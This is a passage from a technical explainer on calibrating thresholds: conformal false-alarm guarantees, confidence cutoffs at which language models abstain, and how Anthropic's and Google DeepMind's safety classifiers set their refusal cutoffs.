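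Suppose the operator has 999 safe cases and a 1% target. If k of them exceed the cutoff, the condition becomes (k + 1)/1,000 ≤ 0.01, so k can be at most 9. The added 1 counts the next, unseen case as a false alarm. If the rate is still within 1%, and the next case is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, its chance of being a false alarm is at most 1%. For an all-or-nothing loss like this one, the procedure is the same as split conformal prediction.

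The loss must never increase as the cutoff rises. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. The FPR meets the condition because raising a cutoff never adds a false alarm. Precision can fall as the cutoff rises, because a higher cutoff can remove proportionally more true flags than false ones, so an operator can't put a precision target directly into the formula.

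### On average or with high probability

The conformal guarantee is an average over both the choice of calibration data and the new case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states. Bates, Candès and colleagues remark that a method that works on average for different researchers may not satisfy any one of them. An operator has only one calibration set and keeps using the cutoff computed from it. In the example with 999 cases, the realised FPR exceeds 1% for about 46% of possible calibration sets and 1.5% for about 7%.

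Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 calibration images to set a cutoff for a model that marks tumours in medical images, so that it would miss 10% of tumour pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87% but varied between splits, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

The stronger alternative limits how often an unlucky calibration set leads to a bad cutoff. In *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) require the true risk to be at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets. Their procedure computes an upper confidence bound on the risk at each cutoff and keeps only cutoffs where the bound is below α. For false alarms, this becomes a binomial calculation like Tong and colleagues'. The table gives the number of false alarms each method allows on the calibration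 set for a 1% budget.

| Harmless calibration cases | Plain quantile | Conformal (on average) | Binomial bound (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0 | no finite cutoff |
| 300 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 99 | 83 |

In each row, the conformal correction removes only one false alarm, which matters for small calibration sets but has almost no effect with 10,000 cases. The high-probability bound is much stricter at 1,000 cases, where it reduces the expected FPR to about 0.5%.

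The choice of bound also affects how many calibration cases are needed. Hoeffding's inequality requires the FPR on the n calibration cases to be below α − √(log(1/δ)/(2n)). With a 1% budget (α = 0.01) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), that is impossible with fewer than about 15,000 cases, even if none triggers a false alarm. With the exact binomial calculation, 299 cases without a false alarm are enough. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues present Hoeffding's inequality only as an illustration and recommend the binomial for every loss that is either 0 or 1.

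Both versions assume that the operator fixed the budget in advance. An operator who chooses a budget after comparing the results for many needs a bound that holds at every cutoff at once. In an example with 1,000 calibration cases and 90% confidence, from Bates, Candès and colleagues, such a bound raises a nominal 2.5% to 3.8%. For a single cutoff chosen in advance, it would be about 3.1%.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies both kinds of control to streams of scores. It suggests the high-probability version when a single violation would be serious and calibration data is plentiful. That seems right for a classifier that blocks paying users, where the operator will keep one cutoff for months. A company that recalibrates hundreds of small filters might reasonably care more about the average.

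### What the guarantees leave out

These guarantees all depend on the calibration cases resembling the harmless traffic. *ConformalGuard* shows that if no event's probability differs by more than ε between the two, the FPR is at most α + ε. With a 1% budget, an ε of two percentage points could therefore raise the FPR to 3%, and operators rarely know ε. The paper also tested filters that were calibrated on legitimate email from one source and deployed on legitimate email from another. With a 1% budget, a filter based on BERT, an older and much smaller language model, reached an FPR of 2.1% in one pairing, and GPT-4o reached 1.7% in another. Weighted and adaptive conformal methods try to correct for shifts like these.

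The way operators collect "harmless" cases can break the assumption even before the data shift. Confirmed-legitimate emails are often those that the old filter cleared, an analyst reviewed or a customer vouched for, so they are not a random sample. Some may also be harmful emails that nobody caught. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that such contamination usually makes the cutoff too strict. For example, if 5 of 1,000 cases labelled harmless are harmful and score highest, they take up five of the nine places above the cutoff that a 1% budget allows. The actual FPR then falls to about half the budget, and the filter misses more attacks. If the mislabelled cases score lower than the harmless ones, the cutoff can instead be too loose and the FPR can exceed the budget.

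A guarantee over all traffic also need not hold for each part of it. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) tested this in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* on 15 datasets in which one class was less common, including fraud, disease and equipment failure. They set conformal prediction for 90% coverage overall, and it met that target almost entirely on the common class. For the rarer class, the prediction sets contained the right label only 30.5% of the time on average, and less than 1% of the time for failures of a truck component under some models.

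Computing a separate limit for each class, known as Mondrian or class-conditional conformal prediction, raised coverage of the rarer class to 92.2%. It also raised the share of cases sent to a person from 12.5% to 38.3%. Some of the cases counted as covered had both labels in the prediction set, so a person had to choose between them. A single cutoff tuned to how serious each kind of error is caught 80% of the rarer class without sending any cases to a person.

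A cutoff computed only from harmless cases avoids that failure because it involves only one class. But it can still fail for groups within the class, such as the biologists who trigger most of a filter's false alarms. Setting separate cutoffs for ten groups of users, with 95% confidence that all ten keep the false-alarm rate to 5% or less, would require at least 104 harmless cases from each group.

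A bound on false alarms does not limit how often harm is missed. To limit misses, an operator has to run the same calculation on harmful cases, which are scarcer. In one application, Tong and colleagues forecast state-led mass killings using 6,365 observations, only 60 of which were onsets. Their method reserves half of the onsets for calibration, and about 30 cases are too few to certify a 5% miss rate at even 90% confidence. They suggested accepting a miss rate of up to 20%, which still meant false alarms in up to 40% of the cases with no onset.

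*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* certifies the miss rate of an AI guardrail in which a general-purpose model judges requests according to a system prompt. It searches for a prompt whose miss rate stays below the target instead of moving a cutoff. Prompts have no natural order from lenient to strict, so a search over many of them also has to allow for the chance that one passes the test by luck.

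### Comparisons with simpler methods

*ConformalGuard* compared conformal calibration with three alternatives: a cutoff tuned on validation data, temperature scaling, and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from scores to probabilities. The researchers used three models to separate phishing and spam from legitimate email, with a false-alarm limit of 1%. Conformal calibration used 2,000 legitimate emails, and the test set had 3,911 legitimate and 4,080 unwanted emails.

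| Model | Calibration | FPR | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | tuned cutoff or temperature scaling | 0.8% | 99.6% |
| BERT | isotonic regression | 1.3% | 99.7% |
| BERT | conformal | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | any of the three alternatives | 4.0% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | conformal | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | any of the three alternatives | 1.5% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o | conformal | 0.1% | 56.4% |

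Only conformal calibration stayed within budget for all three models, but it kept GPT-4o within budget by letting through almost half of the unwanted emails. According to the paper, GPT-4o is unsuitable as a filter at that budget.

Coarse scores explain much of the pattern. GPT-4o returned only 10 different scores and Claude 11, so the available cutoffs were far apart for both models. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression can't separate emails with the same score, so they led to the same decisions as the tuned cutoff. Conformal calibration can't separate them either. Raising Claude's budget from 1% to 5% changed nothing, because the next cutoff would have exceeded 5% too. Averaging three varied runs of GPT-4o produced 105 different scores, and detection rose to 73.2% at an FPR of 0.5%.

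Claude's large overshoot is probably weaker evidence about conformal theory than it appears. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, so a true rate of 1% has a standard error of about 0.24 percentage points, and sampling error alone can hardly explain a rate of 4%. The overshoot may have happened because the baseline found the 99% quantile and then flagged everything at or above it, including a large block of tied scores. Counting how many validation emails each cutoff would flag might have avoided most of the error. BERT gave 1,176 different scores, and its tuned cutoff stayed within budget even without any guarantee.

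*Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova, 2026) reports a tougher comparison. The researchers used a tool that checks passport photos against 14 requirements, such as open eyes and no sunglasses. For each requirement, they trained a simple classifier on the tool's outputs. Each check could accept the photo, reject it or ask for a retake. The results below are averages over five splits of a synthetic photo dataset, with the conformal methods targeting 90% coverage.

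| Rule | FPR | Violations flagged | Sent for retake | Violations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 4.8% | 93.7% | 0% | 6.3% |
| Tuned confidence cutoff | 2.7% | 80.0% | 9.6% | 3.9% |
| Two tuned cutoffs | 1.5% | 79.8% | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| Conformal, one limit | 3.5% | 80.8% | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| Conformal, one limit per class | 3.9% | 87.8% | 10.4% | 3.9% |

The tuned rules had fewer false positives than the class-conditional method and required slightly fewer retakes, but the class-conditional method flagged more violations outright. When Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova moved an ordinary cutoff across its whole range, it matched or slightly outperformed the conformal methods, partly because the researchers counted a retake as a missed violation.

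With only two labels, conformal methods also set a cutoff on the same score, so they choose a point on the classifier's trade-off but can't improve the trade-off. A search that aims directly at low error can find a better point, at least on similar data. We should therefore expect conformal methods to match such a search or do slightly worse.

### What a guarantee adds

Computing the cutoff this way lets the operator control an error rate chosen in advance. In the passport study, with a separate limit for each class, coverage of violations averaged between 89% and 92% on all 14 requirements, against a target of 90%. With one limit for both classes, it fell to 37% on one requirement, a check for image posterization. When the researchers changed the target, coverage changed with it. The tuned rules were tuned for something else, and their coverage of violations was a by-product. Coverage under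 the calibrated limits still varied widely between single splits of the data, which is possible because the guarantee applies only to the average.

The control doesn't depend on a good classifier. When Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova removed the most useful inputs, the classifier's false positive rate rose from 4.8% to 40%, but coverage of violations stayed at 94%. The classifier's weakness showed in the sets, 55% of which contained both labels. An operator can see that before launch and reject the classifier, whereas a bad cutoff chosen by tuning may look fine until complaints arrive.

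The safety guarantee doesn't depend on accurate probabilities. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) studied a gate that decides which inputs a simpler, more interpretable model can handle. Recalibrating the gate cut the average gap between its predicted and actual probabilities from 0.18 to 0.06. The bound on violations held with or without this change, and the share of inputs sent to the simpler model changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. How well the gate's score ranked the inputs mattered far more.

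Guarantees are harder to achieve when a system combines many checks. In the passport study, each of the 14 checks had about 90% coverage, but all 14 were right together for only 27% of photos. Raising the target to 99.3% per check brought joint coverage to about 91%, but sent at least 96% of photos for a retake. The class-conditional version needed 139 violations per requirement to set a finite limit at that level, and almost no requirement had that many.

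## Setting the cutoff below which a model declines to answer

In selective prediction, a model answers a question only if its confidence exceeds a cutoff, and otherwise declines. To set the cutoff, the operator runs the model on questions with known answers and compares its confidence with its accuracy. The operator then chooses a cutoff that limits wrong answers, rather than false alarms. A stricter limit lowers the answer rate, which is the share of questions the model answers.

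### Where the confidence score comes from

The confidence score that takes the least compute is token probability, the probability the model assigned to the words in its answer. An operator can also prompt the model to rate its confidence or to judge whether its answer is true, or sample several answers and check whether they agree. Semantic entropy, a common measure of agreement, treats differently worded answers with the same meaning as one answer. A probe can also estimate from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right.

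*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares such signals on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. The table gives the AUROC on four of the paper's six datasets. AUROC here is the probability that a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one.

| Signal | Natural Questions | TruthfulQA | SciQ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
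| Token probability (perplexity) | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Xu and colleagues' probe | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

None of the three simpler signals beat the other two on every dataset, and all three were close to chance on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Semantic entropy did worse than chance on TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, so the model may have repeated the same mistake in every sample.

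The probe measures how strongly the layers that store factual knowledge change the model's internal representation, how far they rotate it, and whether the result resembles the representations that led to earlier correct answers. Xu and colleagues used 80% of each dataset to build and train the probe, while the other signals needed no training. This gave the probe an advantage in the comparison, so its lead may be smaller on unfamiliar topics.

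### The trade-off between errors and answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 test questions and states one of four confidence levels with each answer. The answers it gives with 95% confidence are right 96% of the time, and those at the three lower levels are right 84%, 60% and 30% of the time. The table shows what happens as the operator lowers the cutoff.

| Lowest confidence answered | Right at this level | Answer rate | Wrong answers in total | Error rate among answers |
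|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 288 of 300 | 30% | 12 | 4.0% |
| 85% | 168 of 200 | 50% | 44 | 8.8% |
| 75% | 120 of 200 | 70% | 124 | 17.7% |
| 50% | 90 of 300 | 100% | 334 | 33.4% |

Plotting the last column against the answer rate gives the model's error–answer-rate curve, which researchers usually call the risk–coverage curve. If the confidence signal were useless, the curve would be flat at 33.4%, since declining at random doesn't change the error rate. GPT-4o's results were fairly close to a flat curve in the test by Kumaran and colleagues described earlier. When it could abstain, its answer rate fell from 100% to 43%, but the error rate among its answers fell only from 36% to 31%.

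Even with a perfect signal, a model's accuracy limits how many questions it can answer at a given error rate. The model in the example can answer 666 questions correctly, so at a 5% error rate it can answer at most 701. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives a lower bound on abstention that holds for any data distribution.

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a system that recognises patterns, such as printed characters, should decline to decide. Let a wrong answer cost 1, an abstention cost d, and a right answer nothing. If the model has probability p of being right, answering costs 1 − p on average, so it should answer when

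p > 1 − d.

If an abstention is a quarter as bad as an error, the cutoff is 75%. The rule can also be read off the curve. Raising the cutoff in the example from 85% to 95% withholds 200 more answers, 32 of them wrong, so each added abstention prevents 0.16 errors on average. The increase is worthwhile only if an abstention is less than 0.16 times as bad as an error.

### Putting the cutoff in the question

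Kalai and colleagues suggest turning the same rule into a scoring system for benchmarks. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The 2025 preprint prints 2 for the middle case, but its own formula gives 3.) This is Chow's rule with d = 1 − t.

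The p in both rules is the model's actual chance of being right, which may differ from the confidence it states. At t = 0.75, the model in the example breaks even on its "75% sure" answers only if they are right 75% of the time. They are right 60% of the time, so they average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points each, and the model would do better to abstain. Answering all 200 would reduce its total from 324 points to 204. The operator should therefore set the cutoff on stated confidence at 85%, even though the scoring rule's threshold is 75%.

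Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave four leading models from late 2025 the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark and told them how their answers would be scored. The models abstained more often as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not often enough. With penalties equivalent to 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

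The researchers also tried a simple cutoff based on agreement between answers. Each model answered twice, judged whether its answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. The published scores imply the following shares of questions when the prompt didn't mention the scoring.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Declined, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
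| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check lowered accuracy for every model, so using it would lower a developer's score on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. But with the check, GPT-5 gave 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. For all four models, the check is worth using if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one.

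### Two different guarantees

Conformal abstention uses calibration questions to find a cutoff with a guaranteed limit on errors. In Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' 2024 version, the limit applies to the chance that the model answers a question and gets it wrong, so an abstention doesn't count as an error. Because raising the cutoff never adds a wrong answer, the operator can set it with conformal risk control. With 1,000 calibration questions and a 5% target, the operator can use the lowest cutoff that lets through at most 49 wrong answers.

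In the example, this gives a cutoff of 85%. The model answers 500 of the 1,000 questions and gets 44 wrong, which is 8.8% of its answers. It meets the 5% target because the target applies to errors as a share of all 1,000 questions, including the 500 the model declined, and that share is 4.4%. A model that declined 90% of the questions and got half of the rest wrong would also meet the target.

Xu and colleagues argue that the error rate among the answers given is more useful, since an operator can already see how often the model answers. Their method lets the operator choose an answer rate and then calculates a lower bound on the share of answers that are right. For a 50% answer rate in the example, the bound would be about 91%, almost the same as the calibration result. But the formula treats the model's accuracy on the calibration set as its true accuracy. With 1,000 questions, the measured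 accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the bound can be slightly too high. With their probe, 75% of the answers were right on average across the six datasets.

Guaranteeing a chosen error rate among answers is harder, partly because that rate, like precision, can get worse as the cutoff becomes stricter. Suppose 8 of a model's 100 most confident answers are wrong, but only 2 of the next 100. The error rate is 5% if the model gives all 200 answers and 8% if it gives only the first 100. The number of wrong answers still falls from 10 to 8, so the weaker guarantee doesn't have this problem. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which an earlier method picks the loosest cutoff that passes on the calibration data and then misses its target on new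 questions.

A low answer rate also magnifies a small excess of errors. If errors are expected to exceed the target by β per question asked, and the model answers a share r of questions, the error rate among answers can exceed its target by β/r. An excess of 0.5 percentage points becomes about 0.6 points when the model answers 90% of questions, but 5 points when it answers 10%, enough to raise the error rate from a 5% target to 10%.

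Declining questions also leaves less data, because only the answered calibration questions count. At the strictest cutoff in the example, 12 of 300 answers are wrong, or 4%. The 95% upper confidence limit on the true error rate is about 6.4%, so the operator can't certify a 5% target. To certify it, the operator would need at most 8 wrong answers out of 300.

Wang and colleagues address the first two problems by starting from a cutoff that separate data has shown to be safe, then loosening it by a limited amount. Suppose the target error rate is 10%, and the starting cutoff answers 60% of questions with an error rate of 1.7%. With 1,000 calibration questions, their simpler formula lets the operator loosen the cutoff enough to answer about 55 more of them. If the starting cutoff answers only 10% of questions with an error rate of 5%, the formula allows no loosening. The guarantee holds only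 on average over calibration sets. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) offers a lighter method, but its theory concerns what happens as the calibration set grows without limit.

### Results on familiar questions

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, more directly computed an upper confidence limit on the error rate at each cutoff and kept the loosest cutoff whose limit met the target. They tested seven open models with semantic entropy as the score and repeated each test on 100 random splits of the data. These are the averages for four of the models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, using the exact binomial limit.

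| Model | Error rate with no abstention | 5% target: realised error | 5% target: answer rate | 10% target: realised error | 10% target: answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 4.4% | 66.1% | 9.2% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 4.3% | 57.2% | 9.2% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 4.1% | 39.1% | 9.0% | 60.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 5.5% | 4.1% | 7.1% | 13.2% |

The better models met the 5% target while answering more than half the questions. For Vicuna-13B, an older model, there was no acceptable cutoff in 86 of the 100 splits, so its figures for the 5% target come from the other 14. That selection probably explains why its average error was over the target, since a weak model is most likely to pass when its error on the calibration data happens to be unusually low.

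On TriviaQA, where models write their own answers, Llama-3.1-8B answered 71.6% of questions with a 4.2% error rate at the same target. The method counted an answer as right if it was similar enough to the reference answer, so the guarantee covers similarity to the reference, not truth. Hoeffding's inequality was again much too strict. At the 5% target, it gave no cutoff in any split for six of the seven models, while the exact limit gave one in every split for four of them.

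The formal guarantee doesn't strictly cover these experiments. The proof assumes a fixed list of cutoffs and tightens the limit to allow for the number tested, but the researchers tried every calibration score as a cutoff without that correction. The observed errors suggest the omission did little harm on these benchmarks.

### When the questions change

A cutoff that works on one benchmark may fail on questions from another domain. Kamath, Jia and Liang showed this in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020). Their model was overconfident on questions from outside its training domain, so its probabilities were a poor guide to when it should abstain. A separate classifier trained to predict the model's errors worked better. Including questions from a second domain in the classifier's training data helped, even when the test questions came from a third.

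Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested a similar idea on two small current models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, which choose from a list of options. They fine-tuned each model on four familiar tasks, then used those tasks and two extra datasets to train a score that predicts errors from signals such as the gap between the two most likely options. They used half of the calibration data to build the score and the other half to test cutoffs from strictest to loosest, stopping at the first whose 90% upper confidence limit exceeded the target error rate.

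They then applied each cutoff to nine changed test sets in three training runs, making 27 tests per model. At a 10% target, Qwen3-0.6B's error rate exceeded 10% in 5 tests with the learned score and in 15 with a cutoff on its highest option probability. For Qwen3-4B, the counts were 3 and 5, so the learned score helped the larger model less. A common conformal method, which answers only when its prediction set contains a single option, exceeded 10% in 14 tests for the smaller model and 9 for the larger. This method guarantees how often the prediction set includes the correct option, but not the error rate among the questions it answers.

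On average, Qwen3-4B answered 55.8% of the changed questions with an error rate of 4.8%, well within the target. But that average counts test sets where the model answered nothing as having no errors. The table shows one run with the same fixed cutoff. (The accuracy figures are averages over all three runs.)

| Questions | Accuracy with no abstention | Answer rate | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
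| AG News, with a very uneven mix of topics | 87.4% | 93.5% | 8.6% |
| MMLU, exam questions | 71.3% | 66.5% | 16.0% |
| CLINC150, requests to an assistant | 86.2% | 0% | none answered |
| Financial tweets | 59.5% | 0% | none answered |
| Banking77, bank customers' requests | 56.3% | 0% | none answered |

On MMLU, the error rate exceeded 10% in all 50 simulated streams of questions. The cutoff didn't protect users there because the model was often confidently wrong. It also failed when the researchers removed the right option from familiar questions, leaving only wrong answers. Qwen3-4B still answered about 83% of these questions, averaged over the three runs.

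A 5% target was too strict for the amount of data. When the researchers calibrated only on the familiar tasks, a cutoff could pass only if fewer than about 2–3% of the calibration answers were wrong. In four of the six runs, no cutoff passed. In another, the strictest cutoff failed and ended the search, although looser ones would have passed. This non-monotone behaviour makes the guarantee difficult. The models almost never exceeded the target because they answered only 0% and 1.4% of the changed questions on average, which also made them almost useless.

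### Who gets the abstentions

A single cutoff can make a model decline nearly everything on some topics while answering freely on others, an objection that Saeed and colleagues' results support. Declining all of the Banking77 questions may be reasonable, since Qwen3-4B got almost half of them wrong. But it also declined every CLINC150 request, even though it got 86% of them right. The learned score may have rated that task as risky because it takes the number of options into account, and the task had sixteen.

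Hard questions can also account for a disproportionate share of the errors, as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) points out. For example, if a model answers 800 easy questions with 24 errors and 200 hard questions with 76 errors, its overall error rate is 10%, but 38% of its answers to hard questions are wrong.

The usual remedy is again a separate cutoff for each group, which the paper on hierarchical control extends to groups within groups. Saeed and colleagues tried separate cutoffs after training Qwen3-4B further on some of the new topics. The model then got 96.3% of CLINC150 requests right, but the shared cutoff still made it decline all of them. A cutoff computed from 160 labelled CLINC150 examples let it answer 68% of the requests, with an error rate of 3.4%.

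The same remedy did badly on the financial tweets, where their own cutoff let the model answer 14 of 300 and 5 of those answers were wrong. For Banking77, no cutoff passed, so the model still declined everything. With 160 examples per topic, a few lucky answers can make a bad cutoff look safe. The minimum of 59 cases for certifying a 5% error rate applies here only to questions the model answers, and every answer must be right. If the model answers 30% of a group's questions, the operator needs about 200 labelled examples from that group, and considerably more if any answers are wrong.

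Separate cutoffs can equalise error rates, but they generally can't also equalise answer rates. If one group's questions are harder for the model, that group will get either more abstentions or more mistakes. These experiments compared topics and levels of difficulty, not groups of people, but the same choice arises if users' language or profession makes their questions harder for the model. Sometimes no cutoff helps. On Banking77 and the financial tweets, Qwen3-0.6B was wrong 30–60% of the time even on the 5% of answers in which it was most confident, so serving users with such questions would take a better model or a better confidence signal.

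## Setting thresholds on classifiers that block requests

Developers rarely know which of their users' requests are harmful, so they often set the cutoff of a blocking classifier by how many requests it refuses overall. Anthropic's researchers choose a refusal rate on a public set of conversations and move the cutoff until the classifier meets it. Researchers at Google DeepMind instead test their classifiers on labelled requests, give each kind of error a weight and choose the cutoff that minimises the weighted total.

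### A refusal target on public conversations

Anthropic calls its classifiers "constitutional" because a language model generates their training data from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses one classifier to check prompts and another for responses. The response classifier gives a score after every token, and the system stops the response as soon as a score passes the cutoff. A version aimed at chemical weapons refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds held out from training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. This version raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

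Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared that design with three newer ones that use an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt. They tuned cutoffs to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and then measured refusals on Anthropic's traffic.

| System | Refusal target on WildChat | Refusals in production | Computing cost (last generation = 100) |
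|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 0.1% | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.1% | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.1% for the second stage alone | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production system | – | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The production system's figure comes from a month of shadow deployment in December 2025, when the classifier scored live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything.

All three systems tuned on WildChat refused less in production than the 0.1% target. That is good for users, but Anthropic could have lowered the cutoffs and caught more attacks without exceeding the target. The last-generation system refused about twice as often as the exchange classifier although both had the same target, so a refusal rate on WildChat only roughly predicts the production rate. Some of the difference may be because the two systems guarded different Claude models. The two-stage cascade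 refused less than the target partly because its second stage receives only what the first has flagged, so it can't refuse more than it would alone.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the production system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. But their own version of the older design already refused just 0.073% of requests, so most of the improvement came before the new architecture.

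### Why a flag rate is not a false-positive rate

The production figures count every refusal, including correct ones. If π is the base rate, the flag rate is

flag rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR.

An operator who knows only the flag rate can't tell how many flags are correct and how many are false positives. Suppose a classifier screens 10 million requests a day, flags 0.05% of them (5,000), and catches 90% of the harmful ones. If 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, 90 of the flags are correct and the false positive rate is 0.049%. If 1 in 2,500 is harmful, 3,600 are correct and the false positive rate is 0.014%.

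When harmful requests are rare, the flag rate is an approximate ceiling on the false positive rate, so a flag rate of 0.05% is good evidence that the average user seldom triggers a false alarm. Changes in the flag rate over time are hard to interpret, since a rise could mean more misuse or a worse classifier. The flag rate also doesn't measure how many harmful requests the classifier catches, because a classifier that flagged 0.05% of requests at random would have the same rate.

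The 0.1% target on WildChat is also a flag rate. Some of the flagged conversations may deserve a refusal, in which case the false positive rate on WildChat is below 0.1%.

### Low averages and hard questions

Some users, like the biologists in the earlier example, can face far more refusals than the average suggests. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers flagged 26.05% of hard chemistry questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 1.50% of questions from MMLU, an easier exam benchmark. The GPQA rate is compatible with a rise in refusals of only 0.38 percentage points in production because few people ask questions like those. If such questions were flagged at the same rate in production, they could have made up at most about 1.5% of traffic. A chemist who asked ten of them would still expect two or three refusals.

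Tuning a threshold on average traffic doesn't control how many harmless requests it blocks in a particular field. When Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe with separate classifiers, all tuned to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the classifiers did. WildChat presumably contains too few of those requests for the difference to noticeably affect the overall refusal rate. A developer could add a second limit, on a labelled set of harmless science questions, and use whichever cutoff blocks fewer requests, but the classifier would then miss more attacks in the area it is meant to protect.

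### Cascades

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the system it replaced. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this with a two-stage cascade, in which a lightweight classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra compute but doesn't block anyone, so the first-stage threshold can be much lower.

They chose a cutoff for the first stage that flagged the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming, in which people try to break the safeguards. They set the second stage's cutoff using ordinary conversations and the 0.1% target. The first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second and used about a third as much compute per exchange. For every 100 exchanges, the first stage therefore uses 100 units of compute and the second uses about 30, so the first accounts for roughly 77% of the total.

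The production system therefore replaces the first stage with a linear probe, which reuses activations that the model has already computed and costs almost nothing. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. For those exchanges the final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score,

where both scores are logits, the raw outputs before conversion to probabilities. With 5.5% escalated and 0.05% refused, about 1 escalated exchange in 110 ends in a refusal. Keeping the probe's score in the final decision helps because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. In tests on recorded jailbreak attempts, combining them worked better than combining two separate classifiers, although the researchers chose the weights in those tests on the same data they reported.

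OpenAI's biology filter also has two tiers, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, its first tier is a fast classifier that decides whether the content is related to biology. Only biological content goes to the second check, which costs more to run. A topic is probably easier to recognise than an attempt at misuse, so the first tier can be set to miss very little. However, it also escalates every ordinary biology question, so the filter costs more to run when users discuss more biology.

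In either design, a request that the first stage lets through never reaches the second. If the first stage caught 95% of harmful requests and the second caught 85% of those, the filter would catch about 81%. Tuning the second cutoff could not recover the 5% that the first stage missed.

### Weighted errors at Google DeepMind

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their findings informed the misuse probes that Google has since deployed. To set a cutoff, they measured error rates on several validation datasets and minimised

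Σ wᵢ × errorᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The weight is 50 for the false positive rate (FPR) on ordinary requests, 5 for the share of attacks missed, and 2 for the FPR on "hard negatives", harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Kramár and colleagues explain that attacks are very rare and ordinary users should almost never be blocked, but an occasional block on a hard negative is acceptable.

These weights apply to rates, so they don't mean that a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss. By the cost rule, they imply that a miss is (1 − π)/(10π) times as bad as a false alarm, or about 10,000 times as bad if 1 request in 100,000 is an attack.

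The weight for hard negatives did not affect the cutoffs because the validation data contained only short ordinary requests and short attacks. Minimising the formula therefore meant minimising 50 × FPR + 5 × miss rate on those two datasets. The hard negatives appeared in training and in the final tests.

Kramár and colleagues made the test data different from the validation data to avoid judging a cutoff on the distribution they had tuned it for. For example, all of the ordinary requests in the test set were about programming, but none in the validation set were. The table compares three probes against Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was prompted to detect attacks in each request.

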